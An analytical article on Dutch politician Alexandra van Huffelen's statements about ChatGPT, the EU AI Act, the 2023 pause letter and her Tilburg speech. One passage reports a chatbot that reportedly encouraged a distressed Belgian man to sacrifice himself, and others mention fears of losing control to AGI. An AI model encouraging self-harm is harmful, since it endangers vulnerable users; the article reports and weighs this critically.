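# Alexandra van Huffelen on ChatGPT and the risks of generative AI

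## Van Huffelen's office and the record of her statements

Alexandra van Huffelen (born 1968) is a Dutch politician of Democrats 66 (D66), a liberal party. From 10 January 2022 to 2 July 2024 she was state secretary for Kingdom Relations and Digitalisation, a junior member of Prime Minister Mark Rutte's fourth cabinet with her own portfolio. On 30 November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes essays and computer code. ChatGPT is the best-known example of generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code on request. For the rest of her term, Van Huffelen was largely responsible for telling the Dutch parliament and public what the government thought of such systems.

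Little of Van Huffelen's earlier career involved technology. According to the CV published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, she began at the housing ministry in 1992, and later worked for the energy company Essent, served as an alderman in Rotterdam and managed Amsterdam's public transport company before becoming a senator in 2019. The IT trade paper Computable called her appointment a surprise because she had no demonstrable record in running government IT, and predicted that she would depend heavily on her senior officials.

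Van Huffelen knew from her previous post what harm a government algorithm could do. As state secretary for Finance from January 2020 to January 2022, she was responsible for benefits and customs and dealt with the aftermath of the childcare benefits scandal. The tax office had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a biased algorithm. Rutte's third cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. His fourth, in which Van Huffelen handled digitalisation, fell in July 2023 over asylum policy.

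Van Huffelen has been president of the executive board of Radboud University in Nijmegen since 1 February 2025. According to the university's *Executive board* page, she also chairs D66, whose members elected her in November 2024. She still held the university post on 4 November 2026, when Van der Hulst and Decates (2026) interviewed her for *Alexandra van Huffelen legt uit waarom ze de ABC-eilanden bezocht* about a student recruitment trip to Aruba, Bonaire and Curaçao.

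### What she could decide in The Hague

Interior Minister Hanke Bruins Slot set out Van Huffelen's tasks in a decree, the Staatscourant's *Besluit Taakomschrijving Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022). They included passports, the population register, government IT and relations with the Caribbean parts of the Kingdom. The most important for AI were transparency and standards for algorithms "in society and government", the national digitalisation strategy, and disinformation. She had to act within the policy that the Interior Minister had set, and the decree gave her no power to license, restrict or forbid an AI product.

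On disinformation she shared the work with Bruins Slot, who according to Computable handled the constitutional and administrative side. Responsibility for the rest of digital policy was spread across the cabinet. Van Huffelen and three ministers explained the division to the lower house of parliament in a letter of 8 March 2022, the Tweede Kamer's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2022). Van Huffelen had overall direction. Micky Adriaansens, the Minister of Economic Affairs, kept the digital economy, telecoms, innovation policy and the European digital market. The Minister of Justice and Security was responsible for cybersecurity, the Minister for Legal Protection for data protection, and the education and health ministries for their own fields. According to the letter, Van Huffelen was not a minister at home, but the cabinet let her use the title "Minister for Digitalisation"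 abroad to show how important it considered a leading role in Europe.

The most concrete new institution in Van Huffelen's portfolio was the algorithm supervisor. The cabinet wanted a body to oversee checks on algorithms for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness, and placed it inside the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), the independent regulator that enforces privacy law. Van Huffelen was its point of contact in the cabinet. She could help set its task and budget but could not choose its cases, because the regulator is independent.

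After July 2023 she worked in a caretaker cabinet, which has resigned but stays on until a new cabinet takes office. By convention such a cabinet starts little that is controversial, and parliament can put subjects on hold until there is a successor. She kept her AI tasks. In the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Besluit Taakomschrijving Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023), a new Interior Minister, Hugo de Jonge, repeated the entries on algorithms and disinformation word for word and added a good deal of other work, including the follow-up to the government's apology for slavery and the personnel policy of the civil service. Somebody else would probably have to carry through any new Dutch law she promised from then on. Her successor was Zsolt Szabó, a manager at the IT company Capgemini whom the far-right Freedom Party had nominated,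 as Kroet's *Incoming Dutch far-right digital minister to prioritise AI* reported in June 2024.

### What lay in Brussels

The AI Act, the EU regulation that would bind companies like OpenAI, began as a European Commission proposal on 21 April 2021. The member states' governments, meeting as the Council, and the European Parliament then each had to settle a position before negotiating a final text with the Commission. The Netherlands took part through the Telecom Council, the meeting of ministers responsible for telecoms and digital affairs. Van Huffelen attended such meetings, but she shared responsibility for the Dutch position with the Minister of Economic Affairs, who sent parliament the cabinet's position on the Act in November 2022, also on her behalf. The two were still reporting jointly on the Telecom Council in May 2024, in the Tweede Kamer's *Raad voor Vervoer, Telecommunicatie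 en Energie* (2024).

In *Geannoteerde agenda formele Telecomraad 6 december 2022*, Adriaansens (2022) described the text that the governments were about to adopt. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who may receive social benefits. Their makers must manage the systems' risks, meet requirements for the training data, write technical documentation, keep logs and provide for human oversight. Anyone who makes a deepfake (an image, sound or video that AI has manipulated or generated to seem real) must disclose that it is manipulated. National supervisors enforce the rules, and a European board of member states advises them.

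Adriaansens signed that letter on 23 November 2022, one week before ChatGPT appeared, and the governments met six days after it did. Her account of the AI Act contains nothing about chatbots or the large general-purpose models that run them. The Act sorted AI by its use, and because a general-purpose model has no single use, the negotiators had to deal with such models later. In a paper for the Tweede Kamer on the European AI Office, the cabinet recalled that it had pressed, together with other countries, for supervision of these models at EU level. Supervision of the rest of the Act stayed national and was slow to organise. The cabinet was still setting out its plans for it on 20 April 2026, in the Tweede Kamer's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2026), a letter that the state secretary for Economic Affairs sent also on behalf of six colleagues.

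The second relevant European law is the Digital Services Act (DSA). It obliges online platforms to act against illegal content and requires the largest, which the European Commission supervises directly, to reduce wider risks such as disinformation. Roughly, the DSA governs the platforms where content circulates, while the AI Act governs the systems that generate it. In the March 2022 letter to the Tweede Kamer, Van Huffelen and her colleagues said they expected large platforms to counter disinformation and hate speech, and to account for how their ranking algorithms affect fundamental rights and democracy.

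### What she held before ChatGPT

On 30 March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, Van Huffelen spoke in Brussels at a conference on AI and the future of Europe, hosted by Dragoș Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act. *Toespraak Alexandra van Huffelen, 30 maart 2022, Brussel* (Van Huffelen, 2022) begins with the benefits scandal. The government had wrongly accused more than 25,000 people of fraudulent claims and made them pay back thousands of euros. Some lost their jobs, homes or marriages, and some had their children taken into care. As state secretary for Finance, Van Huffelen had met ten of the victims every week.

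She said the tax office had fed discriminatory assumptions into its risk assessment and that the algorithm was biased, especially against women and people with an immigration background. By her account, no human checked the outcome and nobody listened when people protested; even the highest court ruled against them. She concluded that "AI worked as an amplifier", part of the problem but not its heart. She saw AI as making an existing institution worse, and most of her remedies concern the institution: an assessment of the risks to fundamental rights over the whole life of a system, a legal right of complaint, and a human decision wherever a system has a large influence on people's lives. She also mentioned two steps already under way in the Netherlands, creating an "Algorithm Watchdog" and increasing the data protection authority's budget.

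Several of these wishes were in the governments' text by November. Adriaansens counted the right of complaint and the fundamental-rights check among the points won at Dutch request, and the text also included human oversight for high-risk systems. Van Huffelen went further than the cabinet on certification. She said high-risk systems should have a certificate before use, then added: "Personally, however, I would like to see all AI systems being certified". Three weeks earlier she had signed the letter of 8 March, in which the cabinet asked for a prior assessment of high-risk AI only. The Council text also limited prior assessment to high-risk AI.

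The part of the speech most relevant to her later statements is about platforms. She said that Big Tech had to take responsibility for its products and that researchers and supervisors needed better access to its data. She named recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what a user sees next) and deepfakes as systemic risks that the platforms had to manage better. Systemic risks are risks to society at large, such as to public debate, rather than to individual users. Because the DSA was not yet in force, she asked the companies behind the EU's voluntary code of practice on disinformation to promise to label AI-generated or AI-manipulated content in the meantime. She also wanted alternatives to the big platforms and praised PublicSpaces, a group of Dutch public organisations that wants to take the internet back from them.

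Disinformation remained one of her concerns throughout the year. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer of 4 November 2022, less than four weeks before ChatGPT's release, she named disinformation and cyberattacks as serious risks of digitalisation. Her warnings of 2023 therefore continued concerns she had raised before ChatGPT. She was already using many of the same terms, including public values, Big Tech, deepfakes and supervision. In the Brussels speech, though, she placed the duty to deal with deepfakes on the platforms that spread them. She did not yet have an answer about the responsibility of a company whose chatbot anyone could use to write persuasive text.

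### Letters, speeches and debates as evidence

Members of the Tweede Kamer can put written questions to the cabinet. Officials draft the reply, ministries with a stake in it comment, and the responsible minister or state secretary signs it, often on behalf of others too. Longer letters to parliament are prepared in much the same way. DGOO's *Nota Hoofdlijnenbrief digitalisering* (2022), in which Interior Ministry officials asked Van Huffelen to approve the letter of 8 March 2022, shows the process unusually clearly. The officials had worked on the text with her for weeks. They had also sent it to the other ministries, first at working level and then to the directors-general, and had made corrections that they judged did not change the main message. Van Huffelen was due to discuss the letter with Adriaansens the day it went out.

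A letter like that is good evidence of what the cabinet could agree on, but not of what she would have written alone, although she clearly contributed to it. It also doesn't always state the cabinet's aims in full. During the last phase of the AI Act talks, members of the Tweede Kamer asked how other governments stood on treating recommendation algorithms as high-risk. The cabinet replied that negotiating positions were confidential.

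Speeches are closer to her own voice, but officials may have drafted them. According to the DGOO note, the March letter was also expected to be central to what the ministry's spokespeople said about digitalisation. A speech therefore probably repeats cabinet policy unless she signals a departure from it, as she did with "personally" in Brussels. Similar signals are worth looking for elsewhere. Interviews involve fewer people, but a journalist chooses the questions and usually the quotations.

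In committee debates, members could interrupt Van Huffelen and press her for an immediate answer. The agenda usually consists of letters the cabinet has already sent, some of them long before the debate. For the debate of 22 March 2022, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022) lists letters from February and July 2021, before she held the post. The committee adopted the edited report on 7 April. What she conceded or refused under questioning can reveal priorities that a polished letter obscures, though she may also simply have answered in haste.

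Members can also table motions, which are requests to the government on which the whole chamber votes, in a short plenary debate after the committee meeting. The cabinet can advise against a motion or leave it to the chamber's judgement, and a motion that passes does not bind the government as a law would. A motion by Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz asked the government to make a human-rights impact assessment compulsory before anyone uses an algorithm to evaluate people or make decisions about them. Van Huffelen had recommended the same assessment tool to her audience in Brussels. Adriaansens, answering also on Van Huffelen's behalf, did not commit to this and said that such a duty had to be considered together with the coming obligations of the AI Act. Because the government can respond in this way, a motion needs to be followed after the vote.

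Van Huffelen's main statements on generative AI from January 2023 to June 2024 are below. The dates of the news reports come from *Alexandra van Huffelen*, a page where the English-language news site NL Times collects its coverage of her.

- 2023: written answers to members of parliament on ChatGPT and, after the open letter of March 2023 that asked for a pause in training the most powerful systems, on that call
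- 4 September 2023: speech in Tilburg at the opening of the academic year
- 16 November 2023: news report on the government's line on civil servants' use of AI software
- 9 December 2023: reaction to the European agreement on the AI Act
- 18 January 2024: the government-wide vision on generative AI, the cabinet's main policy paper on the subject
- 29 January 2024: news report on her departure from the platform X
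- 2024: the PublicSpaces Conference, for which PublicSpaces' *Alexandra van Huffelen* profile introduced her

Apart from the written answers, every item on this list dates from after the cabinet's fall.

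## Written answers on ChatGPT and on the call for a pause

On 18 January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, Dekker-Abdulaziz and Van Meenen, two members of Van Huffelen's own party, sent twelve questions about AI to her and four ministers. Two press reports that pupils were using ChatGPT to do their homework prompted the questions. Dekker-Abdulaziz and Van Meenen wanted the answers before a committee debate on 25 January, but received them on 13 March. Van Huffelen and Adriaansens signed the answers, also on behalf of the other three ministers. *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Van Meenen (beiden D66)* (Dekker-Abdulaziz, Van Meenen and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives the joint position of five cabinet members, and little in it is recognisably hers alone.

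### ChatGPT at school and at work

The ministers admitted they did not yet know what AI would mean for education. They understood why some teachers were worried, and recalled that calculators and computers had also greatly affected schools, which now use both all the time.

They saw benefits in generative AI more widely. ChatGPT could make writing easier and help with programming, which might raise productivity, and people could use it for fun or to learn a language. They also listed harms. In schools, biased AI could put groups of pupils at an unfair disadvantage, and pupils could cheat on written assignments. Outside schools, ChatGPT could give prejudiced or discriminatory answers despite its built-in safeguards. It could also make it easier to produce disinformation and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money.

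They based their advice to schools partly on what they thought ChatGPT could not do. They wrote that it could produce an explanatory text very quickly but could not derive meaning or context from that text, so critical reading would become more important. The pause letter, dated nine days later, describes AI systems as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". These different views of what AI can do probably explain some of the difference in urgency between the two texts.

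The answers contain one short sentence on disinformation, a recurring concern of Van Huffelen's in 2022. This is partly because the two D66 members had asked about schools, companies and the labour market. The answers on those subjects are much fuller, and a large part of them is about encouraging AI. They mention €80 million until 2035 for a national laboratory on AI in education, almost €230 million for the investment programme AiNed, and an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that large-scale adoption could bring economic growth of 1.4 per cent of GDP a year.

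The ministers made only a weak commitment to further measures. They wrote that they would look at what else might be needed if existing rules and measures proved insufficient, but they didn't say how they would judge this or when they would review it.

The oddest answer is the one on jobs, which the ministers opened with a paragraph written by ChatGPT. The two members had asked for more depth on the opportunities and threats for the labour market. According to ChatGPT, its effect on Dutch jobs was unknown because the model was new and not yet widely used. It might raise efficiency and cut costs in fields such as customer service, automate some tasks and increase demand for people who could work with the technology. The ministers did not give the prompt or comment on the result. The paragraph shows quite well how naturally such text fits into an official document, but it adds no evidence about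 jobs because it has no source. In their own words, the ministers added that AI could make jobs disappear and create new ones, that workers would need better digital skills, and that recruitment algorithms could discriminate. They did not estimate how many jobs were at stake.

Dekker-Abdulaziz and Van Meenen had also asked whether the cabinet would revise its AI action plan of October 2019. The ministers referred them to newer strategy papers and to a committee of civil servants that follows the technology. But in the plenary debate on 28 March, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Kunstmatige intelligentie*, Dekker-Abdulaziz called the plan far out of date and tabled the motion that led to the government-wide vision.

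### The pause letter and Van Huffelen's reply

On 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on more advanced AI.

The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks of new technology. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Training is the stage in which a company builds a model, before the public can use it. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts were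 to audit compliance. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field, and, according to Computable, Jeroen van den Hoven, professor of ethics and technology in Delft.

On 30 March, Leijten, a member of the Socialist Party (SP), put five questions about the letter to Van Huffelen (*Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP)*, 2023). Leijten asked, among other things, whether Van Huffelen agreed with the call for a pause in the *use* of far-reaching AI, which the signatories had not asked for. The Future of Life Institute explained on 31 March, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that the pause would not affect the use of systems already on the market.

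Van Huffelen's reply, in Leijten and Van Huffelen's *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP)* (2023), is dated 27 June. If the laboratories had stopped on the date of the letter, more than half of the six months would already have passed. The British government had been quicker. Answering a question about the same letter on 17 April, Scully (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, brought up doubts about whether some of the signatures were genuine. The institute had already admitted that people had added false names to the list. Van Huffelen left the signatures alone and dealt with the proposal itself, also on behalf of the Minister of Economic Affairs. Her argument runs as follows:

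1. She recognises concerns that the signatories raise, and it is good that they draw attention to them.
2. Their call is largely about future developments, whereas generative AI is already having an impact, for example through disinformation and in education.
3. A pause does not solve these effects.
4. It is therefore important to take action now as well.

She then called the letter a boost for the Dutch and European approach to "human-centred" AI, the cabinet's term for AI that is safe and transparent and respects fundamental rights. The signatories' demands and her reply compare as follows.

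| What the signatories asked for | What Van Huffelen offered |
|---|---|
| A pause in training, by government order if necessary | Neither yes nor no; a pause does not solve present effects |
| New and capable AI regulators | A coordinating directorate at the data protection authority, at work since January 2023; supervision under the AI Act once the text was final |
| Auditing and certification | AI Act requirements that a system must meet before it reaches the market |
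| Public money for technical safety research | The ROBUST research programme and the ELSA labs, which study ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI |
| Liability for harm that AI causes | Nothing |
| Watermarks and other means of telling synthetic content from real | Nothing |
| Tracking of highly capable systems and large computing capacity | Nothing |

The cabinet may have had policies on the points left blank in the table. The EU was working on product liability, as Rajkowski, a member of the liberal VVD, noted in a motion on 28 March, and Van Huffelen had asked platforms in 2022 to label AI-generated content. But the table shows that much of the letter was about government, and that she could have endorsed much of that part without endorsing a pause.

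Her second step is therefore only half right. The pause concerned models that did not exist yet, but the letter also covered harms that had already begun. The first danger in its list of questions is that machines will "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", which is the disinformation problem she named as a reason to look beyond the letter. The next question is about the loss of jobs, which she and Adriaansens had discussed in March. The signatories then turn to nonhuman minds that might replace people and to the loss of control over civilisation. Van Huffelen said nothing specific about either in her reply, although she commented elsewhere in 2023 on AI that matches human abilities.

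The third step holds for the pause the signatories wanted, under which ChatGPT would have stayed online and pupils could still have handed in essays it wrote. The step is much less convincing as an answer to Leijten's own question, because halting the use of such systems would have affected both of Van Huffelen's examples. She wrote only of "a pause" and did not point out that Leijten and the signatories meant different things by it.

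### Acting now and pausing

Van Huffelen concluded that action was needed now *as well*, which is compatible with a pause. She showed that a pause would not be enough, but she gave no reason in her reply to reject one, such as that it would do harm, would not work, or would take effort away from present problems.

The institute said that the two were "not mutually exclusive challenges". It was speaking for itself and not for every signatory, but the letter also proposed that developers work with policymakers on regulation during the pause. The two tasks would also have fallen to different people. A handful of companies could train models beyond GPT-4, and Dutch schools and supervisors could have carried on as before while those companies waited. The most plausible conflict is over political attention, if ministers had spent their time in Brussels campaigning for a moratorium while the AI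 Act was still being negotiated. Van Huffelen may have had this conflict in mind, but she didn't mention it in her written answers.

The pause also faced practical objections. The Netherlands could not order an American company to stop, "more powerful than GPT-4" was hard to measure in advance, and competitors might catch up. The institute answered the last two by proposing the amount of computation in a training run as a rough measure of power and arguing that six months was too short for others to catch up. It also conceded that the government measures would take longer than six months. This is a weakness in the proposal, because the laboratories could have resumed training before the new regulators existed, whereas a binding law like the AI Act has no such end date.

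Still, the signatories had a good argument about timing. AI development had already outpaced the governments once, when ChatGPT was released just as they were about to adopt their text of the AI Act. Van Huffelen herself wrote to Leijten that the pace of development brought uncertainties. A pause was the only measure under discussion that would have slowed development, while her own measures would at best have helped the government keep up with it.

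The AI Act was still under negotiation, and Van Huffelen based her description of it on the Council's 2022 text. She did not say whether ChatGPT would count as a high-risk system. Members of the Tweede Kamer raised the delay again in the following parliamentary year, asking what the cabinet could do in the years before the Act applied in full, according to a later set of answers from the Tweede Kamer.

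For the short term, Van Huffelen referred Leijten in a footnote to three earlier sets of answers. One is the set of 13 March, which includes support for schools and teachers, and another, also published by the Tweede Kamer, deals with AI in education. So there was some immediate action on schools, mainly guidance, training and research. The answers of 13 March also contain a warning about disinformation, the other present harm she had named, but no measure against it.

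Leijten had also asked whether Van Huffelen agreed that the social questions raised by AI deserved a public and political debate and that tech companies should not settle them. Van Huffelen answered "Yes" and wrote that the questions deserved a broad dialogue, but she did not repeat the part about the companies. She wrote of a shared responsibility that included the providers of AI, and praised the Netherlands AI Coalition, in which government and business work together. The signatories of the call for a pause were blunter, and wanted no such decisions left to "unelected tech leaders".

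### Learning from a technology already in use

In both sets of answers, Van Huffelen relied on the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an independent body that advises the Dutch government on long-term questions. In *Opgave ai*, written for the WRR, Prins, Sheikh and colleagues (2021) compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the combustion engine. They called these "system technologies" because they spread everywhere, keep improving and make other inventions possible. People can use such a technology for almost anything, so nobody can predict which public values it will affect, or how. They gave the example of the car, for which seat belts, driving tests, number plates and airbags came one by one, and nobody could have foreseen them all at the start.

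Van Huffelen concluded from this that society needed a continuous debate, and that the government should regularly gather signals from society and take a "learning approach". The Dutch cabinet had already accepted the WRR's view of AI as a system technology in its *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2022), which she co-signed. In the annex, *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport ‘Opgave AI’*, it used the same term, calling a human-centred and learning approach the foundation of its AI policy.

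Prins and colleagues' advice on learning is mostly about the government's own use of AI. They recommend starting with small projects, evaluating them in short cycles, and allowing mistakes within the limits set by public values. They thought legislators, supervisors and courts should learn this way too. Van Huffelen applied the idea to a whole society's dealings with generative AI, which is a considerable stretch. A ministry can stop its own pilot project when it goes wrong, but the Dutch government had no comparable control over a chatbot that an American company had already released to the public.

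The signatories started from the same uncertainty but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that laboratories should develop powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. If effects are unpredictable, as the WRR held, hardly any new general-purpose system could pass that test. Learning by doing is the better policy if society can correct its mistakes in time, as it largely did with cars, but the signatories feared mistakes that it could not correct. Prins and colleagues were skeptical of that fear in 2021, and counted the idea that AI could surpass all human abilities and turn against humanity among the myths about the technology. Van Huffelen did not call the fear a myth in her answers to Leijten, but her approach also depends on the assumption that there will be time to correct mistakes.

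Prins and colleagues did not see unpredictability as a reason to let developments take their course either. They warned that if the government waited too long with broader legislation, some players might gain so much power that it would be almost impossible to reverse.

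## The Tilburg speech and other public remarks

On 4 September 2023, ten weeks after her guarded reply to Leijten on the pause letter, Van Huffelen spoke much more bluntly about the companies that make generative AI. She was giving the keynote at the opening of the academic year at Tilburg University, where she had once taken courses on how computerisation affects government and democracy. Her cabinet had fallen two months earlier.

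The title of Tilburg University's Dutch text, *AI: een missionaire technologie*, is a pun. A Dutch cabinet that has resigned is "demissionair", and one with its full powers is "missionair". Near the end, Van Huffelen said she hoped the next government would stay on the same course, since AI was not "demissionair", meaning that the technology was developing at full strength just when the cabinet had lost much of its power to respond. The university's English version translates the phrase as "a missionary technology", which suggests preaching. The translator also missed a joke in her last lines, where she compared the internet to a garden that should not become the playground of a few "wrestling" tech billionaires. The joke refers to the cage fight that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had been promising each other for months, but the English version has "struggling" instead of "wrestling".

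### "Ordinary" AI and its victims

Van Huffelen began with what she called "ordinary" AI, the algorithms that were in daily use long before ChatGPT. She credited it with finding lung cancer in human tissue and disease in lettuce still in the ground. She then turned to the harm. She said that companies scrape personal data from the internet, and that detailed profiles compiled from it are for sale. She said that recommendation algorithms get people addicted to social media and that disinformation reaches children. She also cited the harm to parents in the benefits scandal. She blamed these problems on the products and services of Big Tech.

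The benefits scandal doesn't fit that explanation, because the tax office itself used the algorithm and demanded the money. Van Huffelen's account of AI's role also changed over the years. In Brussels in 2022, she said AI had amplified the problem but was not at its heart. In Tilburg she said that an "AI risk model" had picked the parents out for checks, and that demands for repayment followed without much further investigation. In March 2024 she appeared at South by Southwest, a technology and culture festival in Austin, Texas. Her biography on South by Southwest's *Alexandra van Huffelen* page (2024) attributes the false accusations to "a faulty artificial intelligence algorithm". The festival notes that participants supply these descriptions, so the wording probably came from her ministry. After she left the government, the new foreign minister also described the scandal as a failure of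 AI. *Speech by Caspar Veldkamp, Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Veldkamp, 2024), delivered at the United Nations that September, uses it as an example of AI going "horribly wrong".

The 2022 version is the most accurate. Calling the system AI is reasonable, because Teng's *Navigating the perilous road of Generative AI* describes a self-learning algorithm that profiled possible fraudsters. But Teng adds that the authorities then penalised families on suspicion alone, which was a human decision. This matters for policy because testing the model before use might have found the bias, but would not have changed the harsh treatment of anyone under suspicion.

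### Generative AI and the climate comparison

Van Huffelen called generative AI an "infinitely greater" challenge, which had arrived just as governments were starting to control the older kind. She wanted extremely fast, large-scale action. She cited a McKinsey estimate that generative AI could add trillions to the world's economies and make millions of jobs redundant, and she suspected that it would change countless fields beyond recognition. She said this was already happening and was not a scenario from *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. She thought governments would not have decades to respond, as they had between the rise of social media and the DSA.

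She later cited a different figure on jobs. In a January 2024 statement (Dutch government, 2024), she used the International Monetary Fund's estimate that AI could affect up to sixty per cent of jobs in developed economies. That estimate includes jobs AI would make more productive, so it isn't directly comparable to McKinsey's number.

Van Huffelen was enthusiastic about some uses of AI. She found it moving that researchers at the University of California had used 250 electrodes and an algorithm to turn a patient's brain signals into words. She also hoped that AI could combine the views of all citizens, so that the people who shout loudest would no longer dominate a democracy. She wrongly said that ChatGPT's texts, pictures from the image generator DALL-E, and AI-made music and video all come from large language models. DALL-E 2, the version available at the time, was mainly a diffusion model,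 which learns to turn random noise into a picture. Her criticism of image generators still holds. She said they produce an average of the images in films and advertising, including the prejudices, so that a black woman appears by default as a caretaker or cleaner.

She wanted coordination at the level of the United Nations because the challenge was so large. It would be comparable to the climate accords and based on science, as climate policy relies on the IPCC, the UN panel that assesses climate research. She introduced this with "wat mij betreft" ("as far as I'm concerned"), which suggests it was her own wish more than settled cabinet policy.

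Climate policy is a poor model for acting at lightning speed. Governments set up the IPCC in 1988 and adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. Van Huffelen had herself just told the audience that the fossil fuel industry first denied the problem and then played it down, and that hard targets came only decades later. She told that story to warn against trusting technology companies' promises, and it works well as a warning. The scientific panel would be easier to copy than the agreement, since governments can agree to collect evidence long before they agree on what to forbid.

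### The race to recklessness

Van Huffelen then said that if governments did nothing, people would be submitting to "four or five white men" who sincerely believe that their billions prove they know what is good for the world. She cited the cage fight as an example of "haantjesgedrag", the strutting of young cockerels, and said that such behaviour leads to a "race to recklessness" in which companies feel forced to release unfinished and untested products.

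This explanation mixes vanity with competition, and the two call for different remedies. If companies feel forced to hurry, more modest executives would hurry too, and only rules that bind all competitors would slow them down. That is a better argument for regulation than the jokes about Musk and Zuckerberg. Her description of the men is also inaccurate for generative AI. At the time, Satya Nadella ran Microsoft, Sundar Pichai ran Google and Jensen Huang ran Nvidia. She had quoted Huang a few minutes earlier on ChatGPT as the "iPhone moment" of AI. Her point about concentrated power still holds, because it depends only on how few people make the decisions.

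Some of her examples of the race are also weak. She mentioned a Twitter bot that its maker hastily took offline after a day or two of wild monologues. This was probably Tay, which Microsoft released and withdrew in March 2016, more than six years before ChatGPT set off the race she was describing.

Her most serious example was a Belgian who had recently killed himself "on the basis of recommendations" from a chatbot. According to Teng, the man had talked with the chatbot at length, and it had "encouraged" him to sacrifice himself to mitigate the climate crisis. That supports the core of what Van Huffelen said, but her wording goes further than the evidence because it makes the chatbot the reason for his death, and suicide rarely has a single cause that outsiders can establish. She could have made her argument with the narrower claim that a company could offer the public a chatbot that produced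 such replies without first having to show that it was safe for someone in distress.

She also accused Big Tech companies of wanting to regulate themselves, and of telling everyone else that they don't understand the technology and should therefore leave the rules to the industry. "You've got to have the nerve", she said. She named no company, but the accusation is too broad because it does not fit OpenAI. *Singapore identifies six generative AI risks, sets up foundation to guide adoption* (2023) reports that OpenAI's leaders had proposed in May 2023 that a global authority, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, should inspect and audit "superintelligence" and restrict its use. They wanted it to concentrate on existential risk and leave individual countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say. A critic could suspect OpenAI of inviting regulation of future systems to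 keep attention away from its present ones, but that is a different complaint from hers.

Her economic argument was about fairness. She contrasted a warehouse worker who can barely make ends meet, and has limited access to the toilet, with an owner who flies into space in his own rocket and thanks the staff for making it possible. She said people in IT like to tell how Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak started Apple in a garage, but today's giants are squeezing the Apples of the future out of the market. OpenAI is evidence both for and against that claim, since it was a young company that beat Google to a popular chatbot, but with Microsoft as an investor.

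### Medicines, food and cars

Van Huffelen several times contrasted generative AI with medicines, food and cars, which she said need testing and approval before they reach the market. Consumers know how many calories a bar of chocolate contains, how much CO2 a Volkswagen Golf emits and what a medicine may do to their blood pressure. She said that with generative AI, they were guinea pigs in a social experiment.

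The three products in her comparison fall under different rules. A medicine needs a regulator's permission, which depends on trials for a stated use. A car model needs approval against technical standards. Most food needs no approval, but it must be safe and carry a label listing its calories. The version of the AI Act that the governments had agreed on was closest to the rules for cars, and required an assessment in advance only for high-risk systems. If Van Huffelen meant the comparison with medicines literally, she was asking for much more, close to what she had described in 2022 as her personal wish that all AI systems have a certificate.

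The biggest problem with the comparison is that a general-purpose model has no stated use. Ansgar Koene, who worked on AI regulation at the consultancy EY, made this point in Singapore in June 2023. According to Teng's report, he likened generative AI to a single vehicle that people might use as a bicycle, a car or a truck, so that a regulator cannot tell which rules to apply. Tests before release can still check for dangerous replies to people in distress, for instance, but they can't cover every use the way a trial covers a medicine's stated use. The Golf is also an awkward example, because Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

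### What she thought of artificial general intelligence

Van Huffelen ended her complaints about Big Tech with five sentences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she described as an AI that can do intellectually at least what a human can. She told her audience that the companies say they will "soon" even come up with AGI. She said this seemed not very likely and even less desirable, and that people "may even be afraid" of that development.

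It is unclear whether Van Huffelen thought AGI itself was unlikely or only doubted that companies would present it soon, because the Dutch pronoun "het" can refer to either. The second reading fits the context better, because she was responding to a boast by the companies. A few minutes earlier, she had also asked whether intelligence was still the exclusive domain of humans, which she would hardly have done if she considered human-level AI impossible.

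Van Huffelen did not say what there was to fear. It could have been the loss of human control, mass unemployment or still more power for the same few companies, and the last would fit best with the rest of the speech. She also proposed nothing specifically against AGI. That is a gap in her reasoning, because governments usually make some preparation for developments that are both unlikely and frightening, as they do for nuclear accidents. She then turned to the cabinet's general digital agenda, which promised that everyone can take part in the digital world, trust it and control their own digital life.

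She had touched on the subject three months earlier at Asia Tech x Singapore, a summit of governments and technology companies. On 6 June 2023 she sat on a panel titled "Pause or Play" with Ahmed Mazhari of Microsoft and Keith Strier of Nvidia. She said that companies such as OpenAI praise their products while warning that AI could destroy humanity. "That's a crazy story to tell", she said, according to *Singapore identifies six generative AI risks, sets up foundation to guide adoption*. She asked Mazhari how he felt about it, since Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Mazhari admitted that she had a point, and said that some who had signed the March call for a pause were investing in their own chatbot a month later.

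Her remark was about the companies' behaviour and leaves open whether the danger is real. The warning is advertising if the companies don't believe it, and if they do, the obvious question is why they carry on. A company may think the technology is coming anyway and would rather build it than leave it to others, which may be a bad reason but isn't an irrational one. IMDA's *Singapore calls for a more interconnected, trusted and inclusive digital economy* (2023), the organiser's summary, records that the panellists noted a "potential existential risk", without attributing it to any of them. Van Huffelen came closer to sharing the warning in Tilburg, where she said that people may be afraid of AGI, than she had in Singapore.

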